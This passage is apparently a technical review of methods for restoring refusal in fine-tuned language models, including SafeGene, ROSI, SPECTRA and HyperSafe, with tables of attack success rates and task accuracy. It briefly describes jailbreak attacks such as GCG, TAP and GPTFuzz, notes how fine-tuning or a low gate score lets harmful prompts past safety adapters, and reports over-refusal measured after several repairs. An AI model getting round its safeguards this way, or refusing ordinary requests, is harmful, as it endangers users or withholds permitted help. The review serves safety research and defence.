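*CLEAR* acknowledges that a harmful prompt largely bypasses the adapter when the gate gives it a low score. This could happen more often if a developer later fine-tunes the model for a task, because the gate would then receive activations it wasn't trained on. The experiments don't include this case. Adapters that are harmless on their own may also be unsafe together, since the model runs on the sum of their changes and nobody has trained or tested that sum.

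## SafeGene: one safety adapter reused across tasks

CLEAR trains its safety LoRA on the model that will use it. A company with ten task versions of one model would have to repeat that training ten times, and again for each new version trained on new data. To avoid this, *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trains one safety adapter for each base model and adds it to every fine-tuned version, whatever the task. If this works, the adapter transfers refusal between tasks, because it is trained without the task models. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who developed PACT.)

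### Learning refusal from a degraded copy

Wang and colleagues start with an aligned model, the teacher. They fine-tune a copy of it on 320 harmful examples, which weakens its refusals, and call the copy the student. Then they freeze the student's weights and train a LoRA that makes it respond to harmful prompts as the teacher does.

RESTA also compares an aligned model with a degraded copy, but it subtracts one set of weights from the other. The difference contains everything that the harmful training changed, including side effects. A trained LoRA can be any low-rank change that restores refusals, and the developer can add a loss that protects other behaviour. The degraded copy gives the LoRA something to learn, since a model that already refuses most harmful prompts would produce only a small loss on refusal examples.

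The training loss is

λ_ce L_CE(harmful) + λ_kl L_KL(harmful) + λ_repr L_repr(harmful) + λ_benign L_CE(harmless).

L_CE(harmful) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. L_KL trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Suppose the teacher would begin a refusal with "I" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30%. A written example that begins with "I" trains the student to prefer "I" alone, while L_KL trains it towards the 70:30 split. L_repr pulls the student's intermediate activations towards the teacher's. L_CE(harmless) is the same loss as L_CE(harmful), but on harmless prompts with normal answers, and it discourages the LoRA from making those answers worse.

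The weights λ are 1 for both L_CE(harmful) and L_KL, 0.5 for the harmless loss and 0 for L_repr, so the reported results don't use the activation term. The LoRA has rank 64, trains for three epochs and changes only the query and value matrices in the attention layers.

The LoRA learns to make up for everything the degraded copy lost, so it may make a less damaged task model refuse more than the aligned model does, as RESTA's vector can when its strength is too high.

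### Choosing the layers

Wang and colleagues expect some layers' updates to contribute little to refusal or to interfere with ordinary answers, so they discard some of them. They run harmful and harmless text through the student with the LoRA attached. At each layer they measure the length of the activation vector for every token and average it over tokens and prompts. This gives μ_harmful and μ_harmless for the layer, which gets the score

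c = max(0, μ_harmful − γμ_harmless),

where γ sets the penalty for responding to harmless text. They keep the updates in the 70% of layers with the highest scores.

A weakness of the score is that it depends on the size of a layer's activations as well as their selectivity. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless text are 12 and 10 in an early layer, and 60 and 57 in a late one. With γ = 1, the early layer scores 2 and the late one 3, although harmful text raises activations by 20% in the early layer and only about 5% in the late one. With γ = 0.5, the scores are 7 and 31.5. The published settings don't include γ. Activations in these networks tend to grow with depth, so the method may favour later layers for reasons unrelated to safety. The score also doesn't directly measure what a layer's safety update does. Removing each update in turn and measuring refusals would test that, but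 would take more compute.

Even so, the selection did better than chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 70% of the updates gave a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy than keeping all of them, but keeping less than 70% made the model less safe. Choosing the same number of layers at random gave a higher attack success rate with similar accuracy. The tests of Safe Pruning LoRA and SafeMERGE lacked this control. However, Wang and colleagues compared the percentages on the same BeaverTails test prompts as their main results, which may slightly favour the 70% setting.

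### One number per layer

To attach the module to a task model, Wang and colleagues freeze the selected updates and multiply each by a single trainable number. A layer of the final model computes with

W + ΔW_task + αΔW_safe,

where ΔW_task is the task update, which stays unchanged, and α starts at 1. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE both alter the task update in the layers they correct.

A new rank-64 LoRA for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 parameters to train. If a layer's query and value matrices are both that size, their LoRAs would have 1,048,576 parameters in total, which SafeGene replaces with one number. Keeping 70% of the layers in a 32-layer model leaves 22 numbers to train.

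The saving in computation is smaller, because each training step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards. Wang and colleagues limit the computation by training on only 64 harmful prompts with safe responses and 64 examples from the target task. Five epochs take 640 single-example passes, compared with 45,000 for the original task training.

The loss for this step combines the ordinary losses on the harmful and task examples with two penalties on the scalars,

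0.1 × Σ(α − 1)² + 0.01 × Σ|α|.

The squared term keeps each α near 1, and the other term pulls it towards zero. Wang and colleagues say that together they retain useful updates and suppress unnecessary ones. At these strengths, however, the penalties alone would reduce an update by only 5%, because the derivative 0.2(α − 1) + 0.01 is zero at α = 0.95. A layer's update disappears only if fitting the examples strongly favours removing it.

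Scaling an update by a single number α changes its strength but can't redirect it. A rank-1 update scaled by α adds αb(a·x) to a layer's output for the input x. Suppose a harmful prompt gave a·x = 2 when the adapter was trained with α = 1. If task training changed the activations so that a·x is now 1, setting α = 2 restores the original effect. If a·x is now 0, no value of α restores it, and the developer would need to train a new adapter.

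### Five models and four tasks

The experiments cover five instruction-tuned models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, a small Qwen3, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3-8B. Each is a separate base model with its own module, though Wang and colleagues call them five model families. They fine-tuned each model on four tasks, with 9,000 examples per task and a rank-16 LoRA on all linear layers. AG News and SST2 are the topic and sentiment tasks from the PACT experiments. In MNLI, the model identifies the logical relation between two sentences, and in BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a passage.

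They measured safety on three sets of harmful prompts: 1,733 from BeaverTails, 520 from AdvBench and 760 from DirectRefusal. The main safety judge was BeaverDam, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. The table averages ASR over the prompt sets and over the four tasks:

| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, SafeGene | Task accuracy, plain LoRA / SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 90.8% / 91.0% |
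| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% | 87.4% / 87.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 87.8% / 87.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% | 93.4% / 94.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 91.0% / 90.3% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% | 90.1% / 90.1% |

SafeGene lowered the average ASR in all 20 combinations of model and task. The reduction varied by model, from 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It ranged across individual combinations from 2.8 points for Llama on BoolQ to 26.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on AG News.

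On average, the repaired models were safer than the aligned models they came from, but only because of two of the five. GLM had lost almost no safety in fine-tuning, yet SafeGene halved its ASR. Qwen2.5-1.5B's ASR ended nearly 12 points lower than before fine-tuning. In these two models, SafeGene strengthened refusal beyond its original level, either because the module was stronger than the damage required or because it contains safety training that the aligned model never had. SafeGene roughly restored the other three to their original level, with an average ASR of 32.3% before fine-tuning and 33.6% after the repair.

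Overall accuracy rose from 90.06% to 90.12% when Wang and colleagues added the safety module. An odd jump in GLM's accuracy on AG News, from 89.8% to 95.7%, accounts for the rise. The other 19 combinations of model and task lost a quarter of a point on average. None of them gained as much as one point, and the largest loss was 1.2 points. GLM also scored 99.6% on BoolQ after plain fine-tuning, compared with 80% to 89% for the other models. GLM's pretraining data may have included the test questions, or the scoring may contain an error. Either way, the other four models' accuracy results are good evidence that the module barely interferes with these tasks.

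SafeGene had only a modest gain from fine-tuning to preserve. In the PACT experiments, Qwen2.5-7B already scored 87.2% on SST-2 and 83.2% on AG News before fine-tuning. With SafeGene, it scored 96.6% and 90.9% after fine-tuning, so the model probably kept nearly all of what it had learned.

### Most of the benefit comes from direct reuse

To find out how much the scalars matter, Wang and colleagues attached the same selected updates to Qwen2.5-7B with every α fixed at 1. They measured ASR on the BeaverTails prompts:

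| Task | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, α fixed at 1 | ASR, α learned | Accuracy, α fixed at 1 / learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 50.6% | 35.3% | 34.3% | 90.4% / 90.9% |
| SST2 | 56.4% | 36.4% | 34.9% | 95.6% / 96.6% |
| MNLI | 43.4% | 36.5% | 35.0% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
| BoolQ | 47.9% | 35.7% | 34.2% | 87.2% / 87.9% |

Fixing the scalars instead of learning them raised ASR by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Averaged over the tasks, the unadjusted module lowered ASR by 13.6 points and learning the scalars lowered it by another 1.4, so direct reuse provided about 91% of the reduction. Fixing the scalars also lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points.

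The small difference, which Wang and colleagues treat as support for recalibration, is better evidence that a safety adapter can work on a task model with no adjustment. That claim is more useful, because a developer with no examples from the target task could add the adapter and expect most of the protection. The evidence comes from one model and one set of prompts, and nobody has yet shown that the claim holds for Llama, where the full method achieved the least.

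After the SafeGene repair, the four models' ASRs were within about a point of one another, though they had ranged from 43.4% to 56.4% before it. A module of fixed strength should leave the worst-damaged models less safe than the others, as RESTA did. One explanation is that SafeGene's module is strong enough to restore refusal fully on all four tasks, and that the remaining third is mostly judge error.

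### Comparison with Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and SaLoRA

Wang and colleagues ran three earlier methods on the two Qwen2.5 models. Safe LoRA projects the finished update, SafeMERGE mixes safety training into selected layers, and SaLoRA constrains the fine-tuning itself. The ASR in this comparison averages only the BeaverTails and DirectRefusal prompts. Each cell gives task accuracy, where reported, then ASR:

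| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – / 35.4% | – / 43.4% |
| Plain LoRA | 90.8% / 47.5% | 87.4% / 54.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 90.6% / 40.6% | 87.9% / 52.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 90.8% / 37.8% | 87.2% / 42.0% |
| SaLoRA | 90.9% / 36.8% | 86.5% / 46.4% |
| SafeGene | 91.0% / 33.8% | 87.1% / 32.0% |

The paper lists SaLoRA's average on the smaller model as 41.2%, but the four task results average 46.4%, the figure used here. With this correction, SaLoRA falls behind SafeMERGE on that model.

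SafeGene had the lowest average ASR on every task with both models. On the larger model, its lead over SaLoRA was three points, but less than one on SST2, where SafeMERGE and SaLoRA both did slightly better on the DirectRefusal prompts. Its ten-point lead over SafeMERGE on the smaller model is more convincing. All the methods had nearly the same accuracy, so the choice between them on these tasks depends on safety and the resources each one needs.

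The comparison leaves out AdvBench, where SafeGene helped Qwen2.5-7B least. Fine-tuning had raised that model's ASR on AdvBench from 24.2% to 33.7%, and SafeGene lowered it to 29.8%, reversing about 40% of the increase. On BeaverTails, SafeGene reversed all of the increase caused by fine-tuning. Without AdvBench results for the other methods, it isn't clear that SafeGene would still be ahead.

Wang and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. SafeMERGE, SaLoRA and SafeGene all used the same 3,000 safety examples, none of which were in the test sets, and Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE used the same degraded model as their unaligned reference. But the three earlier methods ran with default settings, while SafeGene adjusted its scalars for each task. The CSULoRA experiments showed that Safe LoRA in particular depends on a threshold that suits the model. SaLoRA also serves a different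 purpose, since it can't repair a finished model.

The SafeGene paper does not compare its method with RESTA, the closest earlier one. That comparison would show whether training a LoRA improves on simple subtraction. Training the same LoRA directly on the aligned model, as Mou and colleagues did, would also show whether the degraded copy is needed.

### How far to trust the attack success rates

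The rates in these tables are surprisingly high for aligned models. Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 33.5% on AdvBench before any fine-tuning, whereas Farn and colleagues measured 0.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from the same collection. Either the prompts were formatted differently or the judges used different criteria for a successful attack.

Much of the difference could come from BeaverDam, which PKU-Alignment's *BeaverDam Model Card* describes as a Llama-7B model trained on the BeaverTails dataset. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced that dataset in *BeaverTails*, with over 330,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs. Annotators judged each question and answer together and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include controversial political topics as well as violence and fraud. They agreed with one another on the safe-or-unsafe label for about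 82% of pairs.

BeaverDam does well on data like its training data and much worse on other data. *WildGuard* (2024) compared safety judges by their F1 score, which is 100 for a judge that flags every harmful response and no harmless ones. BeaverDam scored 89.9 on BeaverTails but 58.4 on responses to HarmBench prompts, while GPT-4 scored 86.1 on both.

Two of the three prompt sets also share BeaverDam's origin in BeaverTails. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, built DirectRefusal from a version of BeaverTails to train models to refuse rather than test them. One of its prompts is "Say something bad". The 320 examples that degrade the student also come from BeaverTails. Only the AdvBench set has another source. Averaged over all five models, SafeGene lowered ASR by 10.1 points on AdvBench and by 12.2 on each of the other two, so the benefit isn't limited to BeaverTails material.

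As a check on BeaverDam, Wang and colleagues had a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judge responses from Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 200 prompts from each set for each task, 2,400 responses in all, and counted the attacks that succeeded:

| State of Qwen2.5-7B | Successes according to Qwen3.5-Flash | Rate | BeaverDam's rate on the full prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56 | 2.3% | 31.7% |
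| Plain LoRA | 80 | 3.3% | 42.9% |
| SafeGene | 11 | 0.5% | 32.5% |

Both judges rate the repaired model as safer than the fine-tuned one, which supports the paper's main claim, but they differ on how much damage fine-tuning did and how much SafeGene repaired. Qwen3.5-Flash flagged only 24 more harmful responses in 2,400 after fine-tuning, an increase of one percentage point. By its count, SafeGene then removed 86% of the successful attacks and left the model much safer than before fine-tuning. By BeaverDam's count, fine-tuning did serious damage, SafeGene removed about a quarter of the successful attacks, and the repaired model was slightly less safe than the original.

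Qwen3.5-Flash probably counts too few harmful outputs, because it judges the model's output without the user's question. If a user asks whether to take revenge on a colleague and the model answers "Yes", the output alone looks harmless. BeaverDam is given the question too, but it may flag any reply that doesn't defuse the risk, including an irrelevant one. The true rates could lie anywhere between the two judges' figures.

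If BeaverDam wrongly flags about a third of this model's refusals, that would explain why the model's BeaverTails rates ended near 34% on all four tasks. It would also mean that the repair worked better than the main table suggests. The AdvBench results fit this explanation less well, because the BeaverDam rate there stayed above the aligned model's. People could settle the question by reading a few hundred of the responses, but the paper reports only totals.

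### Short answers, over-refusal and repeated updates

All four tasks have short, fixed answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found with BoolQ that a model trained on such answers may reply to harmful questions with fragments that a judge misreads. SafeGene trains on complete refusals, so part of the measured improvement may come from replacing a stray "Yes" or "Sports" with a full sentence, which changes the format of the reply more than the model's willingness to help with harm. A task with long answers, such as medical advice or code, would separate these effects. It would also be a harder test of whether the module preserves task performance, because a safety adapter has few opportunities to interfere when the model only has to choose one of four topics.

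The largest gap in the evaluation is over-refusal. The module is active for every prompt, and two of the five models ended up well below their original ASR, as one would expect if they had become more cautious in general. Accuracy on the four tasks can't reveal this, since a model that labels news items correctly could still refuse every open-ended question. The harmless examples used to set the scalars come from the task itself, so they guard against over-refusal only on that kind of request. The harmless loss in the first stage should help more widely, but the paper doesn't measure whether it does. In the CLEAR experiments, an always-on safety LoRA more than doubled over-refusal on Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check for excessive refusal themselves. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), which presents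 a later repair method, does report false refusals.

The experiments also don't cover the situation that motivates SafeGene, a model that its developer updates repeatedly. Each of the 20 task models was fine-tuned once from the aligned model, and none was repaired and then fine-tuned again on another task. Later rounds could move the activations further from those the module was trained on, and a scalar can compensate for a weaker signal but not for a missing one. A developer would also have to choose between removing the module before each new round and training with it attached, and Wang and colleagues test neither option. They list several other untested conditions, including multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages and models that use tools.

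Like RESTA's vector, a SafeGene module can be reused only across models fine-tuned from the same base model. Wang and colleagues made separate modules even for the two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each new base model requires its own degraded copy, LoRA training on safety examples and choice of layers. A company that maintains many versions of one model can do this work once for all of them, but a developer with a single fine-tuned model gains little from reuse.

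## Repairing each fine-tuned model: SPECTRA and HyperSafe

SafeGene attaches the same safety adapter to every fine-tuned version of a base model and adjusts only its strength, layer by layer. SPECTRA and HyperSafe fit the repair to each fine-tuned model more closely, and neither needs gradient training on that model. SPECTRA edits the weights to strengthen what remains of the refusal signal. HyperSafe generates a small network that reads the model's activations and stops harmful prompts, without changing the model's weights.

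### Reversing the edit that removes refusal

Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing the refusal direction r from the weight matrices that contribute to the model's running activations. If r has length 1, their edit replaces W with W − r rᵀW. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reversed the sign:

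W′ = W + α r rᵀW.

For an input x, the original output is h = Wx and the new one is h + α(rᵀh)r. The number rᵀh measures how far the original output points towards refusal. With α = 0.5, the edit changes a value of 4 to 6 and a value of −4 to −6, so it amplifies signals against refusal as well as signals towards it.

Chhabra and Khalili used this to repair models damaged by pruning, which deletes less important weights to make a model smaller. They took r from the original model and used it to edit one layer of the pruned one. The effect was modest. After one kind of pruning, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 60% of plain AdvBench prompts. The edit reduced that rate by a fifth, which would leave it at about 48%.

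Rank-one safety injection (ROSI), which Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced a few months later, looks similar but adds a different amount:

W′ = W + α r w̄ᵀ.

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. Multiplying it by x gives the average of the entries of Wx, so the size of the push depends on that average and not on how far the output already points towards refusal. ROSI also edits matrices throughout the network instead of in one layer.

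ROSI worked well on models that already refused most harmful requests. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on the CatQA questions rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while its compliance with harmless Alpaca instructions fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. The smallest model's compliance fell further, from 98.6% to 91.4%. But in one test, ROSI preserved refusals much better than it restored them. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. When ROSI was applied before the same training, the rate afterwards was 98.6%.

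### How SPECTRA limits the edit

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, presents SPECTRA (spectral refusal alignment). It returns to the edit from the pruning study and adds a projector Π:

W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW.

To compute Π, the developer runs harmful prompts paired with refusals through the fine-tuned model and collects one layer's outputs at the response tokens. The ρ strongest directions of those outputs become the columns of U. SaLoRA also uses the strongest directions, but it removes the part of an output that lies along them, whereas Π = UUᵀ keeps that part.

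The effect on any input follows by substitution:

W′x = Wx + α r rᵀΠWx = h + (α rᵀΠh) r.

The edit therefore adds βr to the output, where β = α rᵀΠh. The coefficient β depends on how much of the refusal signal lies in the part of the output that harmful prompts typically use.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, r is (0.8, 0.6), α is 0.5, and the harmful prompts all produced outputs along the first axis. Π then sets the second entry to zero. A new harmful prompt gives h = (5, 0), which the projection leaves unchanged. rᵀΠh is therefore 4 and β is 2, so the new output is (5, 0) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6.6, 1.2). A harmless prompt gives h = (0, 5). Its projection is zero, so β is zero and the output stays at (0, 5). Without Π, rᵀh would be 3 and β would be 1.5, and the harmless prompt's output would also move towards refusal, to (1.2, 5.9).

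Chhabra and colleagues call the edit self-gating because its strength depends on the input without a separate classifier. But in their experiments, Π is much less selective than in this example. For the Llama models, it keeps 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 directions, so a random output would retain about 51% or 76% of its squared length after projection. The edit therefore does little to a harmless prompt only if that prompt's output lies outside the retained directions or has little of the refusal signal in them.

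### Why the aligned model's direction works better

The developer can extract a refusal direction from the aligned model or from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can change the layer and token position where the extraction procedure finds the best direction. The best direction was in layer 14 at the last token of the prompt in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and in layer 13, four tokens earlier, in a medical version of the model.

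Chhabra and colleagues tried both directions at both layers of the medical model, using the edit without Π. They tested each combination against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a prompt, makes the model comply. Before the edit, GCG succeeded on 31% of prompts. The aligned model's direction lowered the success rate to 4% at layer 13 and 20% at layer 14, while the fine-tuned model's own direction lowered it only to 25% and 27%. SPECTRA therefore takes the direction from the aligned model and applies it at the layer found in the fine-tuned model.

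The two directions differ in how selectively an edit along them would act. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose its first word, the aligned model's direction gave a much larger |rᵀΠh| for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. For the fine-tuned model's direction, the two values were close, so an edit along it pushes harmless prompts almost as hard as harmful ones. Greater damage to the fine-tuned model's own direction does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through both models, the separation between the two groups fell by a similar amount along both directions after fine-tuning.

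This may also help explain ROSI's weak repair, if Abu Shairah and colleagues took the direction from the fine-tuned model itself, as they did with each model in their main tests.

The same measurements show where the medical model lost its refusal signal. For harmful prompts, layer 13's contribution along each direction was about a quarter smaller than in the aligned model. A layer can contribute less because its own weights changed or because it receives different inputs. To separate these effects, Chhabra and colleagues fed the fine-tuned model's inputs through both versions of the layer's weights. Suppose the aligned model's contribution were 8 and the fine-tuned model's 6. If the aligned weights gave 6.1 on the fine-tuned model's inputs, the change in weights would account for only 0.1 of the total loss of 2. In the actual measurements, the layer's weights also accounted for almost none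 of the loss, so the rest must come from earlier layers.

Restoring the aligned weights in layer 13 would therefore have recovered almost nothing. SPECTRA instead amplifies the weakened signal that still reaches that layer, which works only if enough of the signal remains. If fine-tuning had erased it completely, rᵀΠh would be zero and no strength α could restore it. The findings about direction and origin come from one medical model, so they may not hold for others.

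### Five medical, legal and financial models

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on models that other groups had fine-tuned and released, three based on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two on Gemma-2-9B-it. This is closer to real use than most earlier tests, in which researchers repaired models they had damaged themselves. Chhabra's team measured in-domain ASR on an existing medical test set and on 201 legal and 142 financial prompts selected from candidates written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

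The attacks besides GCG were GPTFuzz, which alters known jailbreak templates, TAP, in which another model keeps rewriting a request, and adversarial decoding, which changes how the model samples its words. The table gives ASR before and after the repair:

| Model | In-domain prompts | GCG | Adversarial decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% |
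| Llama-2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 15.0% → 13.0% | 58% → 0% |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% |

The repair worked best on Gemma. On the financial prompts, successful attacks on the Gemma finance model fell from 102 to 10. On the Llama finance model they fell from 12 to 10, a difference that could easily be chance. That model had less room to improve on those prompts, but GCG still succeeded against it nearly half the time after the repair. SPECTRA used no medical, legal or financial safety data, so the in-domain improvements on the other four models are good evidence that a general refusal signal also covers specialist requests.

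It is harder to tell whether SPECTRA *restored* refusal, because the paper gives no ASR for the original aligned models on these tests. All three Llama models already had an ASR of 0% on plain AdvBench prompts before the repair. Some of their weakness under attack may predate fine-tuning, in which case SPECTRA strengthened refusal beyond its original level.

The medical models' scores on medical questions did not change. The Llama finance model gained 3.3 points on financial questions and the Gemma finance model lost 1.3. The Gemma finance model also lost 5 points on BoolQ and 3.5 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a benchmark of long conversations, some scores rose and others fell by several points, but the models did so badly before the repair that these changes are hard to interpret.

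### Over-refusal compared with other repairs

SPECTRA is one of the few repair methods with a published over-refusal test. Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions before and after the repair, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the model had refused. They did the same for five other methods. The table gives the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, for SPECTRA and two of the others:

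| Model | SPECTRA | ROSI | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, finance | +1.3 | +7.3 | +16.4 |
| Gemma-2, medical | +0.3 | +5.7 | +11.2 |
| Llama-2, finance | +0.1 | +9.5 | +13.7 |
| Llama-2, law | −0.8 | +6.9 | +19.1 |
| Llama-2, medical | +0.2 | +8.1 | +14.4 |
| Average | +0.2 | +7.5 | +15.0 |

The figures for SPECTRA are reassuring for developers, at least for ordinary requests. The Llama finance model's result is weak evidence, though, because the edit barely changed the model's behaviour under several attacks and so was unlikely to make it refuse ordinary requests either. Alpaca instructions are also an easy test, and XSTest would be a better way to check whether the repaired models had become overcautious.

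The comparison between methods is weaker. The paper reports no ASR for the other methods on these five models, so we can't tell whether the extra refusals from ROSI and SafeMERGE made the models safer or whether the researchers applied those methods too strongly. Activation addition, which adds the refusal direction to the activations of every prompt, was almost certainly too strong, since it raised the refusal rate by 94 points on average and the models refused nearly everything. Abu Shairah and colleagues found much less over-refusal in their own test of ROSI, where compliance with Alpaca instructions rose by one point for Llama-2-7B-Chat and fell by one point or less for most of the larger models. However, they edited aligned models, while SPECTRA's comparison edited fine-tuned ones, and the strength may have differed too.

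SafeMERGE's 15 points still deserve attention, because extra caution could partly explain why it left several models safer than their aligned versions.

### A separate search for every model

Chhabra and colleagues set the strength α and the rank ρ separately for each model. On the attention output matrix, α was 0.07 for the medical Llama model, 0.1 for the other two Llama models and 0.01 for both Gemma models. On the MLP output matrix, α ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 for Llama and was zero for Gemma, so the Gemma repair changes only the attention output matrix.

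The formula appears to use r at its original length, which would explain why a strength of 0.01 has such a large effect. If r had length 1, that strength would change the refusal signal from one matrix by only about 1%. Since r occurs twice, the effect grows with the square of its length, so a strength of 0.01 with a direction of length 20 would act like a strength of 4 with a direction of length 1. A developer therefore can't simply copy a strength from one base model to another.

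The search also requires a measure of success. For the medical Llama model, the paper plots GCG's success rate at different strengths, but GCG is also one of the attacks in the final results. Chhabra and colleagues don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the settings, so their results may be somewhat better than a developer would get on new attacks. The edit takes little computation, but running attacks at several strengths takes much more.

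The experiments don't isolate the benefit of Π. The edit lowered GCG's success rate on the medical model to 4% without Π and to 6% with it, but at different strengths. Π should help by reducing over-refusal, but Chhabra and colleagues don't report over-refusal for their edit without Π. ROSI can't substitute for the edit without Π because it adds a different amount and edits more layers.

### HyperSafe generates a filter from a model's activations

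*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by training a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a description of a fine-tuned model and produces a filter for that model, called a safe side network.

The filter is a small transformer with 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the main model's, and adds 3% to 4% to the model's size. Each of its layers receives

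μ × (compressed activation from the main model) + (1 − μ) × (output of the previous filter layer),

where the hypernetwork sets μ. After reading the whole prompt, the filter gives it a score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the unchanged fine-tuned model answers the rest. CLEAR's gate also scores each prompt from the model's activations, but it uses the score to set the strength of a safety LoRA.

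To describe a fine-tuned model, HyperSafe runs it on 50 prompts from its task and averages the last-token activations at each layer. Aliev and colleagues call the result an activation fingerprint. They split each layer's average into its direction and the logarithm of its length before passing it to the hypernetwork.

Training the hypernetwork requires many examples of fine-tuned models with suitable filters. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of two base models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on each of 22 datasets. For each version, they trained a filter to distinguish about 7,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts from ordinary prompts for its task. All the filters started from the same initial weights so that corresponding entries would play similar roles. They then trained the hypernetwork both to reproduce these filters and to generate filters that classify prompts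 correctly. In each of three runs, they used 18 datasets for training and held out four for testing.

### Results on models the generator had not seen

The next table averages the share of harmful responses over the 12 held-out versions of each base model:

| Base model and prompts | Aligned | Fine-tuned | With HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
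| Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

The rate stayed below 1% for every held-out model on every set of prompts. It was also below the aligned model's average in every row, so HyperSafe is stricter than the model whose refusals it is supposed to recover. The results on AdvBench and HEx-PHI are the most convincing because their prompts were not used in training. The tests include no jailbreaks.

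BeaverDam, the judge in the SafeGene experiments, also judged these responses. It flagged only 4.0% of the aligned Llama-3-8B's answers to BeaverTails prompts, whereas the same model's ASR averaged 36.7% over SafeGene's three prompt sets. The choice of judge therefore can't fully explain SafeGene's high rates.

Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen. Ten of the 12 Llama versions lost less than half a point. The version trained to classify news lost 3.5 points, and the one trained on Dolly's general instructions lost 3.4 points from a starting score of 37.8. If these losses came from wrongly refused prompts scoring zero, the filter would have blocked about 4% of the news articles and 9% of the Dolly instructions. This is indirect evidence of over-refusal, which Aliev and colleagues do not measure directly.

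The filter's harmless training examples all came from the model's own task, so a filter for a multiple-choice model could learn to recognise the question format instead of the absence of harm. Such a filter would do very well in these tests but refuse ordinary questions in a different format. Aliev and colleagues showed how much the harmless examples matter by removing the hypernetwork's loss on harmless test prompts. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9% because the generated filters blocked too much.

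### Does each model need its own filter?

HyperSafe argues that a general-purpose filter can't account for what fine-tuning did to a particular model. On Llama-3-8B, the paper reports a harmful rate on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier, and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But without a filter, none of the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful responses to more than 41.7% of those prompts, and adding a filter can't raise that rate. The 53.6% must therefore be the share of prompts that Llama Guard 4 failed to flag, many of which the model would have refused anyway. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and 6.7% in HEx-PHI, so the real gap in harmful responses is probably small on those benchmarks.

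A better comparison would use one side network, trained on all 18 tasks together, for every held-out model. The paper doesn't include this comparison, and some of its other results suggest a shared filter might do well. Filters generated for models fine-tuned with LoRA worked equally well on fully fine-tuned versions, lowering the average harmful rate from 14.6% to 0.1%. Replacing the task's own prompts in the fingerprint lowered average accuracy by only 1.5 points and raised the harmful rate to 0.3%.

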